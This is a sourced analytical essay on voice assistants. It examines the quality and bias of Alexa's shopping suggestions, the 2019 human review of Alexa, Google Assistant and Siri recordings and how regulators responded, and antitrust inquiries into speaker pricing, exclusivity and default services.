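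The products with the Amazon's Choice label did have good ratings. Although 77% of them were not among the five cheapest products on the page, the cheapest products may have been smaller packs or lower in quality. Someone who wants twelve batteries doesn't benefit from finding a cheaper pack of two. The figure therefore shows that Amazon and its customers meant different things by "well-priced," not that customers overpaid.

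The phrase "a top result" was more clearly misleading. The 19% figure depends on reading it as "the top result," as 62% of respondents did. Another 33% expected only that the product would be among the first five results, but about 52% of the products were not. For 66 of the 251 requests, the product that Alexa called a top result was not on the first page.

Across all 1,000 requests, Alexa chose the first result in Amazon's own search 32% of the time.

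Dash and colleagues also estimated how much these choices affected sellers. They assumed that a shopper reads down the search page and clicks on each product she reaches with probability p = 0.35, because about 35% of Amazon shoppers click on the first result. A product ranked r then gets (1 − p)^(r−1) times as much exposure as the first one. A product that Alexa selects gets an exposure of 1, so the bias in its favor is

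bias = 1 − (1 − p)^(r−1).

For a product ranked third, the exposure on the website is (1 − 0.35)² ≈ 0.42, so the bias is 0.58. For the first result, the bias is zero. The bias averaged 0.52 over all requests, with 0.43 for Amazon's Choice and 0.68 for "a top result."

This formula leaves out part of the effect of voice, because it gives the first search result on the website an exposure of 1, the same as the product Alexa selects. The researchers assume that only 35% of shoppers click on the first result, whereas everyone who asks Alexa hears its selection. An assistant that always chose the first result would nearly triple that product's exposure, but the formula would still give it a bias of zero.

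The formula also doesn't show whether Alexa's choice was worse for the customer. Amazon doesn't disclose how it awards the Amazon's Choice label, but Cheris and colleagues thought it probably considered sales, ratings, return rates and whether Prime members could get fast delivery. These are sensible criteria for someone buying a product without seeing it, and they could lead to a good choice from further down the page.

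So Dash and colleagues asked the same 100 people which product they would rather buy. They used 30 requests for which Alexa's choice differed from the first search result, and showed each person ten pairs of products with their titles, prices, average ratings and numbers of ratings. People preferred the first search result in 732 of the 1,000 comparisons. That result won at least 60% of the votes for 22 of the 30 requests, while Alexa's choice did so for only two. Respondents often said they trusted a well-known brand or a rating based on many reviews. They often chose the cheaper product when the brands or ratings were the same.

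This is the best evidence that Alexa's suggestions were often poor. If the 30 requests were typical, people would have preferred the first search result for about half of all requests, since 73% of 68% is 50%. But the respondents weren't spending their own money, and they didn't see delivery times, which are part of what Amazon's Choice is meant to indicate. Seventy-two percent of the respondents were men, and most were in their twenties. All the requests came from one Prime account at one Indian address, although the researchers got similar results when they repeated 100 of the searches 14 times over two weeks.

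The first search result is also Amazon's selection, and a shopper who could see the whole page might have preferred a third product to both that result and Alexa's recommendation. The comparison shows that Alexa could have done better by reading out the first result, but not how close that result was to the best one available.

The researchers chose Alexa because it was popular. They did not test its main rival, Google Assistant, so we can't tell from their results whether Google Assistant gave better shopping advice.

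### Whether Amazon favored its own brands

Poor suggestions may simply come from poor software. To find out whether Alexa favored Amazon, researchers would have to count how often it suggested Amazon's private labels, the brands Amazon owns. Dash and colleagues left that for future work.

Cheris and colleagues did count them, in a smaller test on October 31, 2017. They asked Echo devices for products without naming a brand, and Alexa typically offered two suggestions, one after the other. In categories where Amazon had a private label, Alexa recommended it 17% of the time. Private labels made up only about 2% of the units that Amazon itself sold, so Cheris and colleagues concluded that Amazon clearly favored them in voice shopping.

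But that comparison isn't fair, because the 2% covers everything Amazon sold, including categories in which it had no private label, while the 17% leaves those categories out. Search results on Amazon's website are a better benchmark. Cheris and colleagues searched the site in more than two dozen categories with Amazon private labels and found that these brands made up 11% of first-page results. For AA batteries and men's button-down shirts, the share was between 25% and 29%.

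Even the gap between 17% and 11% may not mean much. The newsletter's chart appears to count a request if either of Alexa's two suggestions was an Amazon brand. If 11% of the products on a page are Amazon's, two products picked at random will include at least one Amazon product about 21% of the time (1 − 0.89² ≈ 0.21). If the chart does count requests this way, Alexa suggested Amazon's brands no more often than random picks from the website would have. The newsletter also omits the number of requests the consultants made.

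More troubling, they found that in about 5% of its first suggestions, Alexa named a product that the website marked as "sponsored," meaning that a seller had paid for its position. Shoppers on the website could see the label and trust the suggestion less, but Alexa didn't mention it to voice shoppers.

Researchers have studied private labels on Amazon's website much more closely, and their results conflict. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* started with 11,342 popular searches run in January 2021 and analyzed the 3,492 whose first page included products from brands that Amazon owned or that other companies sold only on Amazon. These products made up 5.8% of the listings but took the top spot in 19.5% of the searches. Competing brands made up 76.9% of the listings and took the top spot in 20.8% of the searches. Sponsored products took the remaining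 top spots.

About 84% of the Amazon products in the top spot were labeled "featured from our brands." Amazon told The Markup that these were "merchandising placements," not search results, and that it did not favor its store brands in search. With these placements included, Amazon's brands had 48% of the top spots that no advertiser had bought. Without them, the share was about 13%. Amazon's brands made up about 7% of the unsponsored listings, so they were overrepresented in the top spot by a factor of about seven with the placements and about two without them.

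The Markup then looked for features that predicted which of the first two unsponsored products Amazon would place higher. Knowing only whether each product was an Amazon brand predicted the order correctly 71% of the time, and it mattered more than star ratings or the number of reviews. But The Markup left out prices because package sizes varied. If Amazon's brands tend to be cheaper, part of their advantage may be deserved.

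*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the data and found that the method also had a problem. Different models predicted Amazon's rankings about equally well but disagreed about which features were important, so Amazon could dispute a conclusion drawn from any one of them. The paper introduced a method that avoids this problem and still found that being an Amazon brand was the most important feature. It also found that whether Amazon was the seller mattered, which the earlier analysis had missed.

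In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) accounted more fully for differences between products. They asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded their search results. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable features, such as price, rating and delivery. They received 30% to 60% as much extra prominence as sponsored products did.

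Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no favoritism in Amazon's German, French and British stores. They ran two tests on more than a million daily observations. First, they checked whether products sold by several merchants became more visible in search when Amazon was the default seller. This happened in only one of eight samples, bestselling products in France, where the advantage was 4.9%. Second, they compared Amazon Basics with similar private labels from other sellers. After they adjusted for differences such as price and quality, Amazon's products were 46% to 50% less visible.

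The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. The Markup and Farronato and colleagues looked at positions in particular searches, while Jürgensmeier and Skiera measured how visible a product was in unsponsored results across the whole store. A pack of Amazon batteries could come first in searches for "AA batteries" but have low overall visibility because it rarely appears in other searches. Jürgensmeier and Skiera may also have excluded "featured from our brands" placements, which account for most of the effect in The Markup's data.

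The findings also depend on what a study adjusts for. Jürgensmeier and Skiera adjusted for sales rank, on the reasonable view that popular products deserve to be easy to find. But a good position also increases sales, so if Amazon promotes a product and it then sells well, this adjustment can make the promotion look justified. Leaving out price can create the opposite error, by making a cheap and popular product look as if Amazon favored it. The evidence seems strongest for the claim that Amazon gave its own brands special placements on its American site, and weaker for the claim that its ordinary ranking favored them everywhere.

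None of these three research teams tested Alexa. Their results would apply to Alexa if it simply read out the first search result, but in India it chose something else 68% of the time. The software that makes the final choice could strengthen, weaken or remove a bias in the search results. The website studies therefore help in judging Amazon's store, whose treatment of rival products later became the subject of antitrust cases, but they can't show whether Alexa favored Amazon.

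Favoritism can last longer if customers don't notice it. In The Markup's survey of 1,000 American adults, only 17% expected the first unsponsored result to be an Amazon brand, while 49% expected it to be the bestselling, best-rated or cheapest product. About 90% didn't know that Amazon owned Solimo or Goodthreads, two of its top-selling brands. Many people would therefore have had trouble recognizing an Amazon product even if Alexa had named the brand.

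Jürgensmeier and Skiera's own survey suggests that people are more suspicious than this. Most respondents believed that Amazon favored its own offers, but most also expected to keep shopping there as before if someone proved it. A rival that exposed the practice might therefore win few customers.

### Whether shoppers were worse off

In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) tested how Amazon's brands affect shoppers. In 2023 they recruited Americans who shopped on Amazon at least two or three times a month, mainly on a computer. A browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one group and a random set of products from another, while a third group saw the usual website. Participants chose products from categories such as batteries, socks and paper towels, and the researchers then tracked their shopping for eight weeks.

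People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times but far fewer reviews. They didn't search for longer or visit other stores more often. They reported being about as satisfied with the products they received as people who had seen Amazon's brands.

Farronato and colleagues then used the choices to estimate consumer surplus, which is what products are worth to shoppers minus what they pay. They estimated that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus by 5.5% in these categories. About a tenth of that loss would come from other sellers raising their prices, and most of the rest from shoppers having less choice. Batteries were among the categories with the largest losses.

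They also simulated a remedy for favoritism, moving Amazon's brands down the page to positions that matched their observable features. Shoppers ended up slightly worse off overall, because a substantial share of them preferred Amazon's brands to the alternatives and benefited from finding them quickly. Their losses outweighed other shoppers' gains. In surveys, participants on average valued an Amazon brand $1.75 less than a comparable $25 product from another company, but valuations varied widely from person to person.

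These results depend on a model of how shoppers respond to prices, and they cover only the short run. If Amazon's prominence discourages other companies from introducing better products, shoppers could lose later in ways the study didn't measure. Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the team completed the research.

The finding about moving Amazon's brands down the page is hard to apply to Alexa. On a website, someone who wants Duracell can scroll past Amazon Basics in a second, so putting Amazon's product first does her little harm. A voice shopper has to listen to the suggestion, reject it and ask again, without knowing what else is available. Favoring a product that some people love and others don't want is therefore more likely to do harm when the assistant names only one product. A screen reduces this difference. Alexa for Shopping, the newer service that Amazon has brought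 to the Echo Show, lets customers browse the full store by voice or touch.

Voice may also change what people buy even when nobody favors a particular brand. *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) reports eleven studies using real voicebots, in which people were more likely to choose an expensive upgrade over a basic version when they shopped by voice than when they used a screen or text. This could raise revenue even for a retailer that recommended products honestly.

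Shoppers who pay for an upgrade aren't necessarily worse off, because the better product may be worth the extra money to them. But if the voice format makes people less careful about price, switching from Alexa to Google Assistant wouldn't solve the problem. Both companies' retail partners would gain from the extra spending, so neither company would have an obvious reason to discourage it. The commercial interest extends beyond these two companies. The Marketing Science Institute's *How Voice-assisted Shopping Drives Up Sales* names Tmall Genie, the speaker from the Chinese retailer Alibaba, among those with millions of users, and suggests that online stores may gain the most from voice assistants.

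None of these studies measured how much money voice shoppers lost by following poor suggestions, but a rough calculation shows how much the average loss depends on the share of owners who shop by voice. Suppose each voice shopper loses $10 a year. The average loss per speaker is then 20 cents if 2% of owners shop by voice, and $2.60 if 26% do. The Echo Dot's holiday discount in 2017 was $20, so even at the higher rate, it would take more than seven years for losses from poor suggestions to cancel out the discount.

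For the average owner, then, the savings on a cheap speaker probably outweighed the harm from bad shopping advice. Judging by the same figures, Amazon probably couldn't have recovered much of the discount by steering voice purchases. Google probably couldn't have won many customers by offering better suggestions either, because hardly anyone chose a speaker for a feature that so few people used.

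A household that regularly orders by voice differs from the average. Cheris and colleagues found that when a customer asked for something similar to an earlier purchase, Alexa first offered to order the same product again. That saves time if the customer was happy with the product. But someone who once accepted a mediocre brand of batteries could keep buying it for years without hearing about another.

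## 2019: Human review of recordings and competition on privacy

Everyone who used a smart speaker sent recordings to its maker. In 2019, journalists revealed that employees and contractors at Amazon, Google and Apple listened to some of those recordings. None of the three companies had told users this plainly. The disclosures make a good test of competition on privacy because buyers now knew about the practice, and any of the three companies could have tried to win customers by handling it better.

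### What the reviewers heard

Bloomberg reported on Amazon first, on April 10, citing seven people who had worked on Alexa's recordings. According to the version in Arkansas Online (2019), Amazon employed thousands of people, from Boston to Bucharest, to transcribe clips and label what the customer meant. Two workers in Bucharest said that each reviewer handled up to 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. Most of the work was dull, but reviewers also heard a child screaming for help, and two of them believed they had heard a sexual assault. Two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance on such cases, they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere.

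In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 leaked Google Assistant recordings. VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* describes how VRT journalists used addresses spoken in the recordings to find some of the people in them, then played them the clips. Google had replaced user names with serial numbers, but this gave little protection when a recording contained an address. Reviewers looked up unfamiliar names on Google or Facebook to check the spelling, and often discovered who was speaking.

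The Guardian followed on July 26 with an account from a Siri contractor, who said reviewers regularly heard medical consultations, apparent drug deals and couples having sex, mostly after false wakes on the Apple Watch and the HomePod. MacRumors' *Apple Contractors Listened to 1,000+ Siri Recordings Per Shift* (2019) relays a calmer account from a second contractor, in Cork, who mainly heard commands and only "occasionally" personal details. Both accounts can be true because contractors listened to more than 1,000 recordings a shift, enough for occasional personal details to come up regularly.

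The companies all stressed that reviewers heard only a small share of recordings. Google said the share was about 0.2% of audio clips, and Apple first said under 1% of Siri activations and later under 0.2% of requests. These percentages apply to each recording, so a user who makes many recordings is more likely to have at least one reviewed. If a household makes ten requests a day and a company selects 0.2% of requests at random, reviewers hear about seven of the household's requests a year. Even with one request a day, the chance that they hear at least one in a year is 1 − 0.998³⁶⁵, or about 52%.

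Users could hardly have learned from the companies that people listened to their recordings. Amazon said in its FAQ that it used requests to "train" its systems, but didn't mention people. Google disclosed in its terms that it stored recordings, but not that anyone listened to them, and in a Dutch video its employees assured viewers that they were not being eavesdropped on. When asked "Are you always listening?", Siri replied, "I only listen when you're talking to me."

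The privacy settings didn't help much either. Amazon let customers opt out of having their recordings used to develop new features, but reviewers could still hear those recordings while doing other work. Apple offered no choice except turning Siri off. Amazon also said that reviewers had no direct access to identifying information, but two weeks after its first report, Bloomberg found that some team members could see users' geographic coordinates and look up their home addresses with mapping software (Price 2019, *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*).

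### How often speakers woke by mistake

Much of the outrage concerned recordings that nobody meant to make. Of the Google clips that VRT heard, 153 (at most 15%) came from false wakes. Alexa's reviewers each transcribed up to 100 such clips a day. Neither number measures how often a speaker at home wakes by mistake. VRT's clips came from one leak, and Google sent reviewers commands that were difficult for its software, so the sample may contain a higher share of false wakes than ordinary use would produce.

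Laboratory tests gave a better idea of how often speakers woke by mistake. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television from 12 shows twice to popular speakers in the United States and Britain. They detected false wakes by monitoring the speakers' lights and traffic to the companies' servers. The highest rate they observed was 0.95 false wakes an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words of dialogue. On some devices, a tenth of the false wakes lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture a sentence or two of conversation.

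At that highest rate, four hours of television a day would set off a household's speaker about four times. Most devices activated less often, and television dialogue differs from family conversation, so this is closer to a bad case than an average one.

For *Unacceptable, Where Is My Privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) played television, news and other recordings to 11 speakers from eight manufacturers to find out what wakes them by mistake. They also searched a pronouncing dictionary for words that sound like wake words. They found hundreds of triggers. For example, "unacceptable" could wake Alexa, and "OK, cool" could wake Google Assistant. Both studies appeared after the scandal, so a shopper in 2018 had no comparable figures, and a company with a better record had no accepted measurement to advertise. Court cases later produced other estimates of false wakes.

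### How the three companies responded

Google initially defended human review. On July 11, in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*, it called the practice "a critical part" of building speech technology and promised to investigate the reviewer who had leaked the clips. It did not announce a pause, but by July 26 it had told a German regulator that it had stopped. Apple suspended review worldwide about a week after The Guardian's article, according to Harding (2019).

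On August 2, Amazon extended its existing opt-out to cover all human review of recordings, GeekWire reported. Amazon's use of human reviewers had by then been public for 16 weeks.

| | First public report | First change | Pause | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | April 10 | August 2 | None announced | Review unless the user opts out |
| Google | July | By July 26 | Worldwide | No audio review unless the user confirms a setting |
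| Apple | July 26 | By August 2 | Worldwide | No audio review unless the user opts in |

The defaults in the last column matter most. Amazon left human review on. To turn it off, a customer had to open the Alexa app and find a page called "Manage How Your Data Improves Alexa," where both options were on by default, according to NDTV. Nothing in the page's title indicates that it controls whether people listen to recordings.

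Apple's announced changes went furthest. In *Improving Siri's privacy protections*, published on August 28, 2019, the company apologized, stopped keeping audio by default and allowed only its own employees to listen to recordings. It planned to resume human review that fall for users who agreed to it.

Google apologized on September 23 (Segarra, 2019, *Google Says It's Cutting Back on Audio Data Collection on Google Home*). Google's *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* pointed out that the company had never stored audio by default. That was true, but a new Android phone asks for permission to store audio early in its setup, so millions of people may have agreed without realizing it, as Tom's Guide's *Google Tightens Voice Assistant Privacy Controls* observed. Google therefore asked existing users to confirm the setting, with a notice that people might listen to their recordings,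 and promised to leave anyone who didn't confirm out of human review. It didn't email these users until August 2020, long after its rivals had settled the matter, according to The Verge.

Both opt-ins cover audio but not text. Apple continued to use computer-generated transcripts of Siri requests without asking users. In April 2026, Google still stated on its safety website that human reviewers, including outside contractors, read the text of Assistant queries after the company had separated the queries from users' accounts. A transcript omits the user's voice and any background conversation, but it can still include a person's name and illness.

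### What Hamburg's regulator changed

Google's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Irish data protection authority normally takes the lead in regulating it. In urgent cases, however, any data protection authority in the EU can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months, as datenschutz notizen explained. Hamburg's authority opened an urgent procedure of this kind against Google after the VRT report, apparently the first use of this power since the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018.

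Accounts differ on whether the authority stopped the reviews. HmbBfDI's annual report, *28. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2019* (2020), states that the authority prohibited them for three months and that Google complied. Google maintained that it had already stopped because of the leak and had told the authority so on July 26, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to halt human review of voice AI recordings*. The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) reports that Google promised a three-month halt across the EU before a formal order arrived. The leak probably started the pause, and the authority gave Google a reason not to end it quickly.

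The regulator's influence on the later rules seems larger. It held that Google could resume only with users' active consent and after warning them about false wakes. On August 26 its head, Johannes Caspar, still said that Google Assistant did not meet essential conditions for operating, according to *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Assistant’* (2019), on the German website datensicherheit.de. Google announced its new consent rule four weeks later. The regulator can't have been Google's only concern, because the company applied the rule worldwide and Hamburg's urgent powers did not extend beyond Germany.

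Hamburg also called on Apple and Amazon to review their practices. Both companies changed their practices within about a day. Amazon didn't answer when GeekWire asked whether regulators had contacted it.

### What owners knew and what they would pay

Many owners couldn't have compared the companies on privacy. For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers and found that almost half didn't know the companies kept their recordings permanently. Only a quarter had ever reviewed their recordings, and very few had deleted any. Since so few people used a control that had existed for years, most Amazon customers were unlikely to use the company's new opt-out.

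Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 smart speaker owners and 17 people without one for *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018). The owners expressed few worries about privacy, partly because they did not fully understand the risks. Many of those without a speaker saw no use for one or did not trust the companies. The people most likely to value a more private speaker had stayed out of the market, and a rival offering one would also have had to persuade them that they needed a speaker.

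Some later research suggests that people mind practices like human review once they understand them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy across the boundary*, surveyed 412 people in China about home assistants and interviewed 40 of them. Perceived risk rose sharply when data left the home and again when the provider shared it with another company. A recording that reaches a contractor has both left the home and been shared. Promises to make data anonymous did little to reassure respondents about sharing with other companies, because they doubted that anyone would keep them. Amazon, Google and Apple had all relied on that kind of promise in 2019. Apple's decision to let only its own employees listen addresses the worry about sharing more directly. However, the survey measured opinions in one country, years later, and not what people bought.

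For *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 180 people that came closer to real purchases. It put privacy information on a label and gave participants a financial incentive to name the price they would really accept. Participants would pay significantly more for connected devices with better practices, and the largest premium was for cloud storage that did not identify the user.

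That seems to conflict with the distrust that Zhang and colleagues found, but a label presents the practice as a fact rather than as a promise that buyers have to trust. Together the studies suggest that some buyers wanted a more private speaker, and that a rival would have needed a credible way to prove its claim. Neither the Echo nor the Google Home carried such a label in 2019.

Owners who worry about being recorded tend to rely on protections they can check. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (Alorini, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 speaker owners in Saudi Arabia who unplugged, muted or avoided their devices. An unplugged speaker isn't recording, whichever company made it. But people who protect themselves this way have less reason to pay for a different brand, like Gabaix and Laibson's hotel guest who brings her own phone.

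### Rivals, or reporters and regulators?

Competition plausibly played a part. Apple had long used privacy to set itself apart from Google and Amazon. In January 2019 it put up a billboard at a Las Vegas trade show saying that "what happens on your iPhone stays on your iPhone." Apple therefore had a lot to lose from reports that contractors were listening to recordings from people's bedrooms. Once Apple had stopped its human review, Amazon would have looked worse the longer it gave users no way to opt out, and it added an opt-out almost immediately.

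This explanation fits the preceding months less well, because competition had neither exposed human review nor ended it. From April 10, Google and Apple could have stopped their own reviews and told Amazon's customers about the difference, but neither stopped. Bloomberg's April article mentioned that people reviewed Siri recordings, but Apple continued the practice until a whistleblower described what the recordings contained. Before July, Apple advertised privacy most prominently but gave users less control over human review than its rivals gave them over some uses of their recordings.

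There is also little sign that customers punished any of the companies. By CIRP's count, Amazon's share of smart speakers in use in the United States had not changed by June 2019. But that was only two months after the Bloomberg report and before the other two disclosures. The count also includes speakers people already owned, so Amazon's share would fall slowly even if new buyers were avoiding its speakers. The figure rules out a mass departure from Alexa that spring, but not a smaller loss of sales or owners using their speakers less.

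The timing fits pressure from reporters and regulators better than it fits competition. Google and Apple each paused human review within weeks of a story about their own recordings, and at the start of August Amazon, Apple and Google were under pressure from the press and Hamburg's regulator. Rivalry may have made each company quicker to copy the others once the first had moved. Because these events happened within a few days, it is unclear from their order how much was due to Apple's example and how much to the regulator's appeal.

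The companies' sources of income explain little about how they handled recordings. All three used human review, even Apple, which had no store or advertising business built on Siri. The need to correct speech recognition is enough to explain this. Afterwards Google, an advertising company, chose a consent rule close to Apple's, while Amazon kept its opt-out. Amazon did not have to match its rivals' better default, which suggests that buyers were not choosing speakers by how the companies treated recordings.

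Makers in the wider market for connected devices don't seem to compete hard on privacy either. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the public documentation for 86 smart home devices. Makers mostly described ways to manage or delete data after collecting it, along with a few practical protections such as mute buttons and processing on the device. They mostly left out the more ambitious protections that researchers had proposed to prevent data from being exposed at all.

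## From 2020: Antitrust inquiries into defaults, exclusivity and self-preferencing

From 2020, companies that made speakers, light bulbs and skills for the two assistants took complaints about Amazon and Google to lawmakers and competition authorities. These companies signed contracts with Amazon and Google and sometimes competed with them, so they could describe terms that users never see. Buyers knew less, because they could not see what Amazon and Google did with recordings and had little way to judge the assistants' spoken suggestions. The companies had their own interests at stake, however, and no court has ruled on most of what they said about voice assistants.

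### Cheap speakers, favored services and rivals' data

The antitrust subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives spent about a year investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, and its Democratic majority staff published a report in October 2020. A staff report can't establish that anyone broke the law, but the staff obtained internal documents, and members questioned Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, at a hearing.

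The inquiries' best evidence on assistants concerned the price of speakers. One outside estimate put the materials in a third-generation Echo Dot at $37.68, and Amazon sold it for $22 on Prime Day in July 2019. Those figures implied a loss of nearly $16 per speaker before any other costs, compared with the $1 or $2 implied by ABI's estimates for the 2017 holidays. Bezos told the subcommittee that the Echo was often on promotion and that its price then "may be below cost." The claim that Amazon sometimes sold speakers at a loss therefore rests on more than a rival's allegation.

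The staff called this predatory pricing, using the term for any below-cost price that a dominant firm charges in a way that harms competition. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs in American courts have also had to show that the company was likely to recover its losses later. That would have been hard to show from Alexa purchases alone, because so few people shopped by voice.

Documents about Prime show that Amazon's managers considered raising prices on locked-in customers. In 2013, an executive recommended that Amazon let Prime grow first and "raise prices later assuming a lower elasticity in future years," when members would be less likely to leave over the price. The fee rose from $79 to $99 in March 2014 and later to $119. This is the pattern Klemperer described for markets with switching costs, but it is evidence about the business behind Alexa, not Alexa itself.

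The staff also accused Amazon of self-preferencing, which means favoring its own products or services over rivals' offers on its platform. Anyone with an Echo can check this for services by saying "Alexa, add milk to my cart," which puts the milk in an Amazon cart. To use another store, a customer has to enable that store's skill and set up a separate billing profile. The default saves time for people who already shop at Amazon and gives other people a reason to start shopping there.

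The evidence that Alexa favored Amazon's own goods is weaker. The staff relied on Bain's flawed comparison of Alexa's suggestions with Amazon's overall sales. They also reported that outside merchants made 42% of sales through Alexa but 58% on Amazon's website. Amazon said people mostly use Alexa to order things like paper towels and batteries, for which its own offers are particularly competitive. That could explain all of the gap or very little of it. A fair test would compare the two shares for batteries alone. Bezos said he didn't know whether Amazon had trained Alexa to favor its products, but "it wouldn't surprise me" if Alexa sometimes promoted them.

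The staff also suspected that Amazon might use its data on which skills people use, and how often, to decide which rivals' skills to imitate. They based this on how Amazon had treated merchants in its store, and gave no example of a skill it had copied this way.

The staff had more specific evidence about device makers. According to a Wall Street Journal article they cited, Amazon told the smart home company Vivint that it could stay on the Echo only if it handed over data from every Vivint device in its Echo customers' homes, at all times. If the account is right, a customer who wanted to control one Vivint device by voice would also have been giving Amazon data from all the others. Amazon also learned about young companies by investing in them. Before it bought the doorbell maker Ring, its employees had seen Ring's plans for future products, and one wrote that Amazon could "easily replicate"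 the hardware for much less than Ring would cost.

Amazon's store gave it further leverage. One device maker, which the staff did not name, said Amazon kept mentioning in negotiations that it could remove the company's product from the store if Amazon's services were not prominent enough on the device. In January 2019, Google employees wrote that manufacturers had a built-in incentive to support Alexa because Amazon might otherwise drop them. Another Google employee compared competing with Amazon in speakers to "fighting a shark on a surfboard," partly because Google had to share its revenue with other retailers. These messages help explain why Google won so little of the market despite giving better answers.

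*Seventeen Flaws in the Cicilline Antitrust Report on Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accused the staff of speculating to paint an alarming picture, making claims with little factual support and defining markets too narrowly. The charge of speculation fits what the staff wrote about skills, but it fits their account of speaker prices less well because Bezos himself confirmed the main point.

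### Two assistants on one speaker

Sonos, an American speaker maker, sold products that worked with both Alexa and Google Assistant, but owners had to choose one in an app. Patrick Spence, the company's chief executive, told the subcommittee in January 2020 that Sonos had developed a way for several assistants to listen on the same speaker, each answering to its own wake word. But he said Google let Sonos offer Google Assistant only if Sonos never made it available alongside another general voice assistant (Spence, 2020, *Written Testimony of Patrick Spence*).

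Spence credited Amazon with supporting the idea, but Sonos (2020) told the subcommittee in written answers that both companies had at first tried to suppress the feature and that only Google still opposed it. Sonos was hardly a neutral witness, since it had just sued Google over patents and its expensive speakers competed with the cheap ones that it accused both companies of dumping on the market. But its claim about Google's contract was specific, and two years later the European Commission reported similar complaints from other companies.

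The restriction matters to users because it makes trying a rival more expensive. An Echo owner who suspects that Google gives better answers has to buy a second speaker to find out. If both assistants were on one speaker, she would only have to say a different wake word. She could ask both what AA batteries cost, or keep Alexa for music and ask Google factual questions. If Amazon's customers had been able to switch one question at a time, Amazon would have started losing requests long before it lost whole households, and it would have had more reason to make Alexa's answers as good as Google's.

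This would help only with things people can compare. They can't learn what either company does with the recording from hearing two answers, and a second wake word creates another way to activate the speaker by mistake.

It could also make speakers more expensive. If Google's assistant could answer through an Echo Dot, Amazon would expect to earn less after each sale and have less reason to sell the Dot below cost. That is a fair argument for letting Amazon keep Google off a $22 speaker, but a poor one for Google's condition, because Sonos's customers had paid for the hardware themselves. Google may have wanted something in return for its software, though, since it supplied it to manufacturers free.

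Google told a Senate subcommittee in June 2021 that users had plenty of choice. *Written Testimony of Wilson White* (White, 2021) said that owners of many Android devices could install Alexa and make it the default, and that some of Google's Fitbit devices worked with either assistant. None of White's examples was a speaker on which Google Assistant and a rival were active at the same time. White also cited an estimate that nearly 70% of Americans with smart speakers would use an Echo that year. That share matters because a restrictive contract usually does less harm when it comes from the smaller competitor. But a manufacturer that refused Google's terms would still lose every customer who wanted Google Assistant.

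Amazon presented itself as the more open company. Its executive Ryan McCrate told the same hearing that Amazon had founded a coalition to give people several assistants on one device, according to BusinessWorld's *Google, Amazon defend home device business in antitrust hearing*. The coalition, called the Voice Interoperability Initiative, started in September 2019 with about 30 companies, but Google and Apple did not join them. Amazon had a commercial reason to favor openness, because it had no successful phone of its own and gained from any rule that let Alexa onto devices that already had another assistant.

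The initiative had some effect, mostly on speakers from smaller brands. Sonos's own assistant, introduced in 2022, could run alongside Alexa but not Google Assistant. In 2023, JBL released speakers that ran Alexa and Google Assistant at the same time, so Google had by then relaxed its condition for at least one manufacturer. The Echo and Google's own speakers, which most people buy, still did not support each other's assistants.

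Amazon, Google and Apple cooperated more readily on the devices that assistants control. In 2019, they joined other companies in developing a common standard for smart home equipment, later named Matter, and the first version came out in October 2022. A light bulb that supports Matter can take commands from Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri at the same time, which makes it cheaper to switch assistants. If ten of a household's devices would not work with a new assistant, replacing them at $15 each would cost $150, or several times the price of a small speaker. With Matter, that cost falls toward zero, although the household still has to buy the new speaker and set up its routines again.

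Sonos was suspicious of Matter too. Its chief legal officer, Eddie Lazarus, called the standard "basically a creature of Google and Apple code" and warned that whoever controls a standard controls the pace of rivals' inventions (MacRumors, 2021). His concern was power over manufacturers. A user who wants to replace an Echo is still much better off with a standard written by Google and Apple than with none. Matter connects an assistant to devices such as lamps, but it doesn't put a second assistant on the speaker, which is what Sonos had asked for.

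### What companies told the European Commission

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, opened an inquiry into connected consumer devices in July 2020. This kind of inquiry examines a whole industry and does not accuse any particular company. According to the Commission's *Final report* (2022), officials sent questionnaires to makers of smart home devices and wearables, providers of voice assistants, companies offering services through those assistants, and organizations that set technical standards. More than 200 companies and 14 standards organizations replied. The companies also handed over more than 1,000 agreements, according to the Commission's summary of the results, *Antitrust* (2022).

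The Commission did not choose a statistically representative sample, so its findings can't show how common a practice was. It also sent its questionnaires to businesses, not users. Many of these businesses depended on or competed with Amazon, Google or Apple, so they knew about the practices but also had a motive to complain. The contracts are a useful check on what they said.

Respondents reported that leading providers tried to be the only assistant on certain devices or to stop two assistants from running together. Sonos had described the same practice in Washington. Some manufacturers also complained of tying, in which a company licenses its assistant only together with its other software. A speaker maker that wants only the assistant then has to take a music app as well, for example, and its customers get a product partly designed by the assistant's provider.

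Providers of music, radio and news worried about default services. A person who asks a speaker for the news usually hears whichever service the assistant uses by default. Respondents said the defaults were often the assistant maker's own services or those of large international companies, at the expense of smaller and local ones. The Commission accepted that defaults can be convenient. Owners may well prefer a default to having to choose a news source before hearing any news, so the harm depends on how easily they can change it later.

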